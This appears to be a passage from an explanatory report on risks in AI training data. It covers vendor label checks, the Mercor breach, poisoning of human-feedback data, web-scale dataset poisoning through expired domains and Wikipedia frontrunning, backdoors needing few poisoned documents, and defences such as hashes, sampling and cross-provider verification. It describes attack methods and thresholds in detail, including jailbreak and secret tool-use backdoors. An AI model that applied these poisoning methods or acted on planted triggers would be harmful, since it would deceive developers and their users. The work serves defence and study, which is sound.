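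Large customers have more power over a vendor than small ones. After Meta invested $14 billion in Scale AI, then the best-known vendor, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reportedly stopped working with it, according to TechCrunch's *Micro1, a Scale AI competitor, touts crossing $100M ARR*. A company that spends tens of millions of dollars a year can change vendors, ask for an audit or pay for exclusive work, but the X-ray firm with its $5,900 order probably can't do any of these.

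Mercor wants more small customers. According to 茄子, the company forecasts that AI start-ups and large companies outside the field will bring it more revenue than the model makers by 2028, and that the model makers' share will fall below a third by 2030. Forecasts made for investors tend to be optimistic, but if this one comes true, many buyers of expert data will be companies without a team to check what they buy.

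### How buyers check labels

The simplest check is to include questions whose answers are already known. Suppose a vendor mixes 20 scans on which several senior radiologists agree into each contractor's ordinary work, and requires at least 18 correct answers. A careful contractor who errs on 5% of scans passes 92% of the time. One who guesses "fracture" or "no fracture" at random passes about once in 5,000 attempts.

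This check would not catch the man with the injury claims from the first section if he got work as a labeller. He would mislabel only the scans with his white square, and none of the known-answer scans has one, so he would pass as easily as an honest expert.

A buyer can also have several people judge each example. If three readers each misjudge 10% of scans, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. ImageNet's makers varied the number of votes by category, because far more people can recognise a cat than a Burmese cat. They had at least ten workers judge a sample of images from each category to learn how many votes that category needed.

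Raw agreement can mislead because two readers who answer "no fracture" most of the time will often agree, whatever the scans show. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this: κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of examples on which the readers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of scans and each calls half of the scans fractures, pₑ is 50% and κ is 0.8. If each calls only 10% of the scans fractures, pₑ is 82% and the same 90% agreement gives a κ of 0.44.

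A majority vote among three readers protects against a lone saboteur, since the two honest readers will outvote him. But it triples the price, so buyers often pay for a single judgement on most of the data. The votes are also independent only if the readers are different people who don't know each other, which is hard to confirm when they work from home through a website.

Labellers often disagree on judgements of taste, which can hide many deliberately false answers. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who trained a forerunner of ChatGPT on human preferences, found that their labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If a contractor reversed 5% of his judgements, his agreement with an honest labeller would fall only to about 71%, and he would seem to have slightly unusual taste. If he reversed 20%, agreement would fall to 64%, which a vendor could notice if it had a second opinion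 on 200 of his judgements.

The third common method is a spot check, in which a senior reviewer repeats a random part of the work. Careless workers usually make mistakes throughout their work, so even a small sample contains some. But a saboteur can change only a few examples, and the next section gives the odds of finding them by sampling. Finding a wrong label also rarely proves intent. Northcutt and colleagues (2021) estimated that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong, with no sabotage involved.

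The vendor usually runs these checks itself, so they protect it from its contractors more than they protect the buyer from the vendor. A developer can check the vendor's work cheaply by including questions it already knows the answers to, without telling the vendor which ones they are. It can also ask the vendor to attach an anonymous contractor number to each label. If a contractor turns out to be unreliable, the developer can remove that person's work and keep the rest of the dataset.

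### Poisoning human feedback

Among other data, experts supply language-model developers with judgments of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict these judgments, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies what a dishonest contractor could do in this process. The contractor writes requests for harmful content, adds a secret word to them, and marks the more harmful of the two answers as better. He hopes the finished model will refuse harmful requests as usual but obey any request that contains the word. The backdoor would be universal because the word should work even on requests that never appeared in the training data.

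The researchers tested this on open models with 7 and 13 billion weights, using a public set of human preferences about harmful answers. Corrupting only 0.5% of the comparisons cut the reward model's accuracy on requests with the secret word from 75% to 44%. The language model was harder to change, and the attacker generally had to corrupt about 5% of the comparisons before the backdoor worked there. He can influence only what the reward model prefers, not the answers that the language model learns from, and much of his influence disappears in the second round of training.

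If a vendor divides an order of 50,000 comparisons equally among 200 contractors, each supplies 0.5% of them. A single dishonest contractor could mislead the reward model, but ten would have to work together to corrupt 5% of the comparisons. All ten would also have to reverse every judgement, and agreement checks would then catch them. A project manager, or anyone who can edit the vendor's database, is better placed than any contractor to carry out an attack on this scale.

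Later research suggested that the attack is easier against some training methods. Many developers now use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Pathmanathan and colleagues (2024) found that corrupting as little as 0.5% of the comparisons could be enough under this method, if the attacker chose the most influential ones. In the order above, one contractor supplies 0.5% of the comparisons.

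Neither result shows what share an attacker would need against a large laboratory in 2026, because the models were small by today's standards and laboratories mix purchased judgements with automatic tests and feedback from other models. The experiments more closely resemble a small developer fine-tuning an open model on bought comparisons. Such a developer could make the attack harder by having one group write the requests and another judge the answers, so that the person who inserts a secret word does not also choose what the model learns from it.

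### The breach, step by step

The attack on Mercor began with LiteLLM, a third-party open-source library that lets a program send requests to many companies' language models in a single format. In March 2026 attackers used a maintainer's stolen login details to publish two malicious versions on PyPI, the site from which Python programmers download most of their libraries. According to Briefly's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 were online for about 40 minutes.

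Forty minutes was long enough to reach many machines. LiteLLM is downloaded millions of times a day, and even one million daily downloads would mean about 28,000 in that time, although many of those would have fetched an older version. The attack was part of a wider campaign, described in Particle.news' *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Breach Tied to LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack*, in which the attackers hid code in popular programming tools to steal credentials (passwords and the digital keys that programs use to open databases and cloud storage). A company would have escaped if it had fixed the exact version of LiteLLM in its settings and waited a few days before updating.

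Mercor has confirmed that the LiteLLM attack affected it, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). LLMBase's *Meta Pauses Mercor Partnership After Data Breach Exposes AI Training Secrets* (2026) mentions a 31 March email in which Mercor told its staff the same. Mercor said that thousands of other organisations were also affected, and that it had moved quickly to contain the incident and had hired outside investigators. Probably the malicious library collected keys on a Mercor machine and somebody then used them to copy files, but Mercor's public statements don't describe that step.

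Much less is certain about what the intruders took. On 30 March a group that calls itself Lapsus$ claimed to have four terabytes of Mercor's data, including contractors' profiles and personal details, recorded video interviews, source code and company secrets. Kannegieter reports that a copy was allegedly priced at $1 million, less than the $1.5 million Mercor was then paying its contractors every day. He also notes that nobody outside knew how much of the stolen data was training data and how much was information about people.

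There is some evidence that the thieves had real files. TechCrunch looked at a sample, and Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that it referred to Slack messages and contained videos that seemed to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The sample can't confirm the four terabytes. It is also unclear who did what. Particle.news' *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM Supply-Chain Breach* notes that researchers suspect a criminal group called TeamPCP of the LiteLLM attack, while the claim of responsibility came from the group using the Lapsus$ name.

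Customers reacted before they knew what had leaked. Wired's report, *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026), cites two sources who said that Meta had stopped all its work with Mercor indefinitely, and a Meta spokesperson later confirmed the pause. Some contractors on Meta's projects could no longer log hours. OpenAI kept its projects going while it checked whether its training data had leaked. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) also mentions an investigation at Anthropic. The laboratories mainly feared that competitors would learn how they train their models. A vendor's instructions and marking schemes can reveal this even if the thieves get none of the finished data.

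Contractors had filed at least seven class actions by 23 April, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs say the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. Plaintiffs also accuse Mercor of sharing data from its monitoring of their computers with clients, and of training clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor says the claims are speculative and that it strongly disputes them. In one class action, the lawyers want to represent more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web, but that figure doesn't establish that each person's data leaked. The section on contracts and law discusses who should pay for such a breach.

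The attack also drew attention to LiteLLM's security certificates. Software companies buy these to show customers that they follow accepted rules, for example on who may access which systems. LiteLLM had used Delve, a controversial start-up that helps companies obtain them. After the attack it moved to a competitor, Vanta, according to Infinity Compliance. The move doesn't prove that LiteLLM's certificates were false, or that better ones would have prevented the attack. A certificate describes an organisation's procedures at the time of an audit, and auditors don't inspect each new version of a library before its release.

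None of this visibly held Mercor back for long. Its June revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year, although Meta's pause was still in force in July. Hindustan Times' *2 Indian-American billionaires double fortunes as AI startup Mercor hits $20 billion* reports that it later raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of October 2025. Mercor might have grown faster without the breach, so these figures don't show that customers were indifferent to it.

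### What an intruder would need to change the data

Accounts of the Mercor breach describe a theft. Poisoning files requires permission to change them, not just to read them. For convenience, many companies issue keys that allow both, so a theft by stolen key doesn't rule out tampering. But a group that wants $1 million for a copy has no obvious reason to alter the original, and every change would have increased its risk of discovery.

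Timing also limits the danger. Someone inside Mercor's systems could affect only work that was still in progress or awaiting delivery, and only until Mercor shut the intruder out. Datasets that Meta or OpenAI had already downloaded to their own servers were out of reach. The intruder would also have needed to know which project belonged to which customer and how its examples were formatted.

The most useful target would be the storage that holds finished judgements before delivery, because the vendor has finished all its checks by then. An intruder with write access there could reverse 5% of the comparisons in an afternoon, which would otherwise take ten dishonest contractors. Access to the marking schemes could be even more powerful, because honest experts following a changed scheme would produce the data the attacker wants, and their agreement with one another would stay high.

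A vendor can make such changes detectable at little cost. The labelling software can compute a checksum for each judgement when the contractor submits it and store the checksums on a separate system where nobody can edit them. On delivery, the buyer recomputes the checksums and compares them with the stored ones. This reveals changes made in storage, but not judgements that were dishonest when submitted. After a breach, the buyer can also pay the original contractors to repeat a few hundred judgements from the suspicious weeks and compare the new judgements with the originals.

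Insiders might have this access too. Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) reports that the lead manager of Mercor's work for Anthropic had embezzled company funds and lost the job. This gives no reason to think that Anthropic's data was harmed, but it suggests that Mercor had trusted one of its most important customers to someone open to fraud. The North Korean infiltration in the headline also raises the question of whether a vendor that recruits thousands of people over the internet knows who they are.

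### The dispute over sales to Chinese customers

By late 2026 the argument about Mercor had moved from data theft to vendors' data sales. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. The figure covers all kinds of data work, and EconoTimes notes that there is no separate estimate for practice environments.

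ChinaTalk named at least nine American companies that sell to Chinese laboratories. It says it saw data showing that Mercor had sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. Its main complaint is that Chinese buyers can ask for the same products that OpenAI and Anthropic bought, and so avoid paying for bad ones. Even when a contract bars a vendor from reselling a product, the vendor still knows which mistakes to avoid in the next one.

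Citing Forbes, Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that Ali Ansari, the head of the competing vendor Micro1, also clashed publicly with Mercor over the sales, and that criticism came from Scale AI's side too. Foody confirmed that Mercor has Chinese customers but said they bring in less than 1% of its revenue, and he denied that Mercor helps them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Forbes had earlier put the Chinese share at 2% for the second quarter of 2026, though the two figures may cover different periods. Micro1 and Scale AI would both gain if American laboratories left Mercor, which is a reason to give the Alibaba records more weight than their remarks.

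On either figure, Chinese sales are a small part of Mercor's business, but they may grow. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* cites two people who say the company plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more Chinese model developers as customers. Other vendors already depend far more on such customers. AfterQuery, for example, earns half of its $100 million in annual revenue from Chinese business, according to a report cited by ChinaTalk.

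The dispute is mostly about national policy, but any developer that pays extra for exclusive data has the same problem. Even if it inspects every example, it cannot tell who else received them. An American laboratory might learn of a resale from a journalist or a competitor. Nobody is likely to investigate for the X-ray firm, so it would do better to buy the cheaper, shared version and assume that others have it.

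## Free datasets gathered from the web: what it costs to poison them

A developer can buy a few thousand labels from a vendor, but large orders are expensive. At the earlier estimate of $1,000 for 5,000 general judgements, labels for a million images would cost about $200,000. Public datasets are free for anyone to use. Their makers use programs to collect pictures or text from the web, often along with the pictures' existing captions.

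Nobody checks every item in a collection that large, and poisoning researchers had long assumed that an attacker could add poisoned data to one. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker would do this and how much it would cost.

### Datasets that are lists of addresses

Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses with a caption for each. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing copies would raise copyright and privacy problems, so the maintainers publish only the list. Each user runs a program that downloads whatever is at those addresses at the time.

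Developers may download the pictures years after the maintainers looked at them. In the meantime, whoever controls a website can replace its pictures, which Carlini and colleagues call split-view poisoning. An attacker can gain that control without hacking anything, because domain names are leased. When an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and decide what later visitors receive. The attacker can't change the captions, because those are in the published list.

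To measure the exposure, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, later adding three newer datasets. They then calculated how much of each dataset an attacker could control by buying $1,000 worth of expired domains at July 2023 prices. The last column shows which datasets come with hashes, fingerprints that let a user check each downloaded picture.

| Dataset | Entries, millions | Released | On expired domains, % | Buyable for $1,000, at least % | Hashes of the images |
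|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC4-FF | 375 | 2023 | 0.14 | 0.01 | None |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 276 | 2023 | 0.24 | 0.02 | None |
| OBELISC | 353 | 2023 | 0.09 | 0.01 | None |
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | 2022 | 0.29 | 0.01 | Added after the study |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2,266 | 2022 | 0.55 | 0.02 | Added after the study |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 1,272 | 2022 | 0.37 | 0.02 | Added after the study |
| COYO-700M | 747 | 2022 | 1.51 | 0.10 | A weaker kind |
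| LAION-400M | 408 | 2021 | 0.71 | 0.05 | Added after the study |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 | 2021 | 1.19 | 0.12 | Added after the study |
| CC-3M | 3.3 | 2018 | 1.04 | 0.08 | Added after the study |
| VGG Face | 2.6 | 2015 | 3.70 | 0.17 | None |
| FaceScrub | 0.10 | 2014 | 4.51 | 0.61 | Yes |
| PubFig | 0.06 | 2010 | 6.48 | 0.32 | Yes |

An attacker could control 0.01% of any of these datasets by buying expired domains for $60 a year or less. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 pictures. Older datasets have more expired domains, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already buy the domains hosting 0.1% of it for under $1,000.

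The attack only reaches people who download the pictures after the domain changes hands. To check whether anyone still did, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of the ten original datasets and logged the visits. They counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the pictures they controlled in a dataset, and if at least half of its requests were for that dataset. Even under this strict rule, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They returned an error message instead of a picture, so nobody received anything harmful.

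"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" describes two tests that the researchers ran on their own machines. In the first, they picked captions from LAION-400M whose pictures were on domains costing $1,000 in total, replaced 1,000 of the pictures (0.00025% of the dataset), and trained a model that matches images with text. The attack made the model misclassify a picture of the attacker's choice 60% of the time. In the second, they tried to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag a chosen picture as indecent, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

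The researchers also looked for signs that somebody had already done this, such as a domain with a new owner and new pictures. They found one such domain in CC-3M, owned by a speculator who returned an advertisement for every request. They found none in LAION-400M, but that search is weaker evidence because more than four million domains had at least one changed picture and the researchers could look closely at only a few thousand.

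### Snapshots of Wikipedia

Text datasets have a related weakness. Wikipedia forbids developers from crawling its live pages and instead releases a copy of the whole encyclopedia twice a month. Editors revert most vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time would rarely end up in the copy.

But the copying program goes through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an outsider can use earlier copies to estimate when it will reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. If he edits the article shortly before that, the copy may preserve his text permanently, even if an editor removes it from the live page an hour later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

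"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that at least 6.5% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia would get into the copy used for training if each were made just before the article was copied. The estimate is based on how quickly editors reverted changes over 18 months of edit history, and no articles were edited to test it. Of 35 other languages examined, 22 were easier to poison than English, with a highest estimate of 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, so an attacker can more easily predict when an article will be copied. These estimates consider only timing. Limits on how fast one person can edit, and bans on abusive accounts, would make a large campaign much harder.

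### What the defences cost

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. With a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, changing one pixel gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same one. If the maintainers publish the hash of each picture they saw, the user's download program can hash each picture it receives and discard those that don't match. The maintainers have to compute the hashes before an attacker buys the domain, because a hash computed afterward would match the attacker's picture.

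Hashes take little computation, but rejecting every file that doesn't match its hash discards a lot of data. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of CC-3M from 2018 and downloaded from the same addresses again in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Websites routinely crop, resize and re-encode their images, which breaks the match just as an attack does. A user who enforced the hashes would lose 62% of the pictures still online.

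A perceptual hash, the weaker kind in the table, stays the same when somebody resizes a picture, so it would save much of that data. But an attacker can construct a poisoned picture with the same perceptual hash as the original. The surest remedy is to publish the pictures themselves, which brings back the storage costs and legal problems.

After the researchers warned the maintainers, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. The check is optional, so developers should make sure it is on. FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one checked them. The three datasets from 2023 came out after the first version of the study but still had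 no hashes.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take an average of 2.5 hours to detect vandalism, so this would protect about 89.5% of articles, as long as the attacker didn't keep restoring the edits from new accounts. Another option is to hold each copy back for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Editors revert about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would leave a fifth as much vandalism in the copy. However, the text would be slightly older, and someone would have to decide which editors to trust. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the study does not report a change to the copying schedule.

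US and allied government agencies published *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide to protecting training data. According to a summary by Periop Leader (2025), a health-care publication, the guide warns that split-view and frontrunning attacks take little effort or money, and advises users to verify the hashes of raw data.

A small developer is more likely to use a dataset that comes as ordinary files, such as a hospital's collection of X-rays. It should still compare the hash of its copy with one from the original publisher, because someone may have altered the files and uploaded them again. For an experiment on AI systems that look for research data, *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) took existing datasets on five topics from open data platforms, altered them to reverse or exaggerate a known finding, and uploaded the altered versions to such platforms.

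### The number of poisoned documents

A hash doesn't help if the page was already poisoned when the maintainers first collected it. For text, the danger then depends on how many poisoned pages an attacker needs, which most researchers until recently expressed as a share of the training data.

A common assumption was that an attacker had to control 0.1% of a language model's training data to poison it. Developers often train these models on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each weight. A model with 600 million weights would then train on 12 billion tokens, and an attacker would have to write about 7,000 documents of typical length to supply 0.1% of them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the attacker would need about 155,000 documents. On this view, large models are safer because no attacker can keep up with the growth of their training data.

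Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and their training sets had 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and the researchers trained each combination of settings three times.

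The researchers tried to make models write gibberish after a trigger phrase, a harmless behaviour that is easy to measure. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with the trigger and ended in random tokens. The researchers then measured the perplexity of each model's output, meaning how unpredictable the text was, with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

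The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training across model sizes, after a similar number of poisoned documents.

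As in clean fine-tuning, the extra text doesn't contain the trigger, so it doesn't correct the mistake. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. In a second experiment, they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples predicted success far better than the share did.

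An attacker who needs 250 documents whatever the dataset's size benefits as datasets grow, because the web offers him more places to put them. In the table of image datasets, the number of pictures he can buy may therefore matter more than the percentage. $1,000 buys about 750,000 pictures in COYO-700M and about 190 in PubFig, although the percentage is higher for PubFig (0.32% against 0.10%). Nobody has shown that the same fixed number applies to images, though the attack with 1,000 pictures in LAION-400M suggests that tiny shares can be enough there too.

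The figure of 250 is easy to overinterpret. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says the result concerns simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. The largest model tested is also small by the standards of 2026. Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a complete attack, because developers train a language model further before releasing it, first to follow instructions and then to refuse harmful requests. When the researchers imitated that stage for the German backdoor, by training the model to answer German questions in English, the backdoor almost disappeared. A real developer would not know which behaviour to train against, so this test may overstate how well the defence works.

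Harder behaviours seem to need far more poisoned data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that would survive later training in an agent model with 4 billion weights, using 100 billion tokens of text. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts after all the training. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, it worked on at most 1.4%. The lowest rate is about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 gibberish documents. Each model was trained only once, so the exact percentages could shift, but an attack of that size clearly did much less here.

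### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker also has to get his documents into the training data, and developers filter what they take from the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied someone who owns no websites and simply posts comments on other people's. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that a comment gets from a random web page into a finished dataset by multiplying three probabilities:

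P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that most open training datasets draw on, and found comments on 3.4%. For the second, they replaced real comments in stored copies of those pages with their own text and ran a standard program that strips out menus and other clutter. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The pages then went through the filters of Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Of the pages with comments, 28.8% passed the rules on length, repetition and the like, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of the rest passed the quality filter, so 5.5% of the pages with comments passed all the filters.

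The product is 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. That is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages chosen at random, or about 6,300 if he chose only pages with comments. At the estimated success rate of 6.5%, the frontrunning attack would need around 3,800 Wikipedia edits within a day or so, and Wikipedia's editors watch for vandalism.

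These calculations probably make the comment attack look easier than it is. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while the gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments contain much less poison than 250 such documents. Some of the sites also require a login or block automated posting. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, so they could not measure how many comments moderators would delete. They also tested only one set of filters, and commercial laboratories may use stricter ones.

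Programmatic advertisements also put text on strangers' pages, but poisoning through them failed completely because browsers load them after the page itself and Common Crawl stores the page without them.

To test whether comments would change a model, the researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a rival, using pairs such as Airbus and Boeing. They then measured how often each model preferred statements that favoured the attacker's choice. The largest model did so 52.5% of the time without poison and 63.7% of the time when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. After it was trained to follow instructions, the figures were 51.3% and 53.6%. Most of the effect had gone in the larger models by then, and a difference of two points may be chance, because there were only 20 test questions for each pair of companies.

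Even that lowest rate amounts to about 520,000 tokens for the largest model, or roughly 10,000 surviving comments. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try nearly eight million random pages to place that many. The study therefore shows that comments can get into training data, but it is weaker evidence that a realistic campaign could influence a finished model.

Developers could make the attack harder by removing comments before filtering, or by comparing two crawls of the same page and distrusting text that appears only in the newer one. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text before training. In the researchers' test, this removed gibberish triggers, but about two thirds of the false claims about companies survived because the rewriting kept their meaning.

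### Fine-tuning on a small dataset

The models in the last two parts all learned from billions of tokens, and a small developer never trains on that much text. Those results apply to the pre-trained model the developer downloads, because somebody else gathered its training text and the developer can't remove a bad page afterwards. The fine-tuning experiments are a better guide for the developer's own dataset.

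Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger. The backdoor worked more than 80% of the time once the data included between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. When they trained an open model with 8 billion weights to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the amount of clean data again made little difference.

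*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) also puts the threshold near 50, for open models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights and datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Its poisoned examples are harder to notice because each pairs a request containing the trigger with the one-word answer "Sure", so a filter that searches for harmful text finds nothing in the answer. The open models learned to say "Sure" and then comply with the request, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo learned to say "Sure" and stop.

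A more specific behaviour took more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes an agent secretly use one of its software tools, in 161 training runs of a model with 4 billion weights. It counted a backdoor as planted if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that threshold, even when they made up nearly half of the dataset, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the dataset, but the number needed was over ten times higher.

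| Behaviour after the trigger | Source | Poisoned examples needed | Other training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | Souly and colleagues | 50–90 | About 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Obeys harmful requests | *The 'Sure' Trap* | About 50 | About 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Secretly uses a tool | *SilentCall* | 750–1,000 | 795 to 3,181 |

Clean data can help the attacker. In *SilentCall*, a model trained on too few clean examples misbehaved without the trigger, which makes the tampering easy to catch. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on a mixture of 30,000 answers. An altered model had written the answers to prompts that began with the name Michael, and the original model had written the rest. When 30% of the mixture was poisoned, the fine-tuned model replied in German to 58.7% of prompts with the name. When the whole mixture was poisoned, it never replied to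 them in German. In this set-up, a developer that diluted suspicious data with good data could have made the backdoor stronger.

The developer does control the learning rate and the order of the examples, and both can affect whether poisoning works. In the experiment with German answers, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 at the highest learning rate to 90 at the lowest. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start and followed them with about 100,000 clean ones, the backdoor faded almost to nothing. A developer with both free and trusted examples could therefore train on the free ones first. This precaution takes little effort, but some backdoors survive clean fine-tuning.

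The figure of 50 scans is only a guess at what an attacker would need against the X-ray firm's classifier. None of these numbers comes from a similar classifier, and the BadNets experiments did not test how few poisoned examples would be enough.

### Inspecting a sample

A developer that can't read its whole dataset can inspect a random sample. If a share p of the records is poisoned, the chance that a sample of n records includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 250 poisoned records among a million, p is 0.00025, and the chance for a sample of 1,000 is about 22%.

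| Poisoned records | Size of dataset | Chance that 1,000 random records include one | Sample for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1,000,000 | 22% | 12,000 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 39% | 6,000 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 99% | 600 |
| 50 | 5,000 | Over 99.9% | 300 |

Small datasets are much easier to check because the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays constant. If that number is 50, they make up 1% of a dataset of 5,000. The X-ray firm could check 300 scans in two and a half hours, at 30 seconds each, and those scans would probably include at least one of the 50. For the million records, a 95% chance of seeing one would take 100 hours of checking, or about $2,400 at the price of general labelling. The same calculations apply to data from a paid vendor.

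The inspector must also recognise a poisoned record when he sees it. If he notices only half of those he sees, the 22% falls to about 12%. A page that breaks off into random characters is obvious, but the answer "Sure" looks like a lazy labeller's work, and a comment that prefers Boeing to Airbus looks like an opinion. On an X-ray, a white square in the corner could pass for a scanner mark. The inspector has a better chance if he compares similar records side by side, because twenty identical squares, all on images labelled "fracture", are harder to dismiss than one.

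## Checking a training run by repeating parts of it on other clouds

A developer who hires a provider to train a model doesn't have the machines to check the work by repeating the whole run and comparing the two models. Paying a second provider to repeat it would double the bill. Jia and colleagues propose repeating only a few randomly chosen parts of the run at other providers. The developer then looks for a provider whose results differ from everyone else's, so it doesn't have to know what a backdoor looks like.

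### How the comparison works

The developer picks a main provider and divides the run into segments of k training steps. After each segment, the main provider returns the current weights, and the developer sends them back with the request for the next segment. For some randomly chosen segments, the developer also sends the starting weights, data and settings to other providers, who run the same k steps.

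Even honest providers return slightly different weights, partly because their GPUs round differently. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small multiplication that amounts to 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001. The correct answer is 0.002. Nvidia's A100 chip returns 0.0020, but its L40S returns 0, because the two chips add and round differently. Such differences build up over thousands of training steps. Checking the run in short stretches keeps them small, because every provider starts each stretch from the same weights.

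A dishonest provider can plant a backdoor with a very low learning rate, which changes the model's behaviour while barely moving its weights. Measuring the distance between two models' weights can therefore miss the backdoor, so Jia and colleagues compare the models' behaviour, using a measure called Zest. For the X-ray firm, Zest would divide a reference scan into patches, repeatedly hide some at random, and record the model's answer each time. It would then fit a simple formula that shows how much each patch counts towards "fracture". The formulas for many reference scans together form the model's signature, and the angle between two signatures is the distance between the models. The reference scans don't need to contain the trigger, because a model that has learned a backdoor also tends to read ordinary images a little differently.

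With 16 providers there are 120 pairs to compare. If at least eight providers are honest, at least 28 of those pairs contain two honest ones, and the distances within those pairs should be almost the same. The developer sorts all 120 distances and finds the 28 consecutive values with the smallest spread. If the main provider is honest, at least seven of its distances to other providers should fit into that group. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares how two sets of numbers are distributed, gives the probability that a mismatch this large would arise by chance. The developer rejects the main provider if the probability is below 1%. The developer has to assume in advance how many providers are honest, because that number determines the size of the group.

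### Results by task and number of providers

Jia and colleagues simulated the providers on separate machines and did not use commercial clouds. In the main experiments, eight of the 16 providers were dishonest and each planted a different backdoor. Some used a white square in the corner of the image, and others used distortions too slight for a person to see. A stretch was usually about five passes through the training data.

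| Task | Honest providers | Dishonest providers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images, 15 settings | 8 | 8 | 239 of 240 verdicts correct |
| Classifying images, stretch starting from random weights | 8 | 8 | 74% of verdicts correct |
| Sorting news articles by topic | 3 | 2 | All five verdicts correct |
| Classifying images, each provider repeating the job five times | 2 | 1 | Dishonest provider identified |

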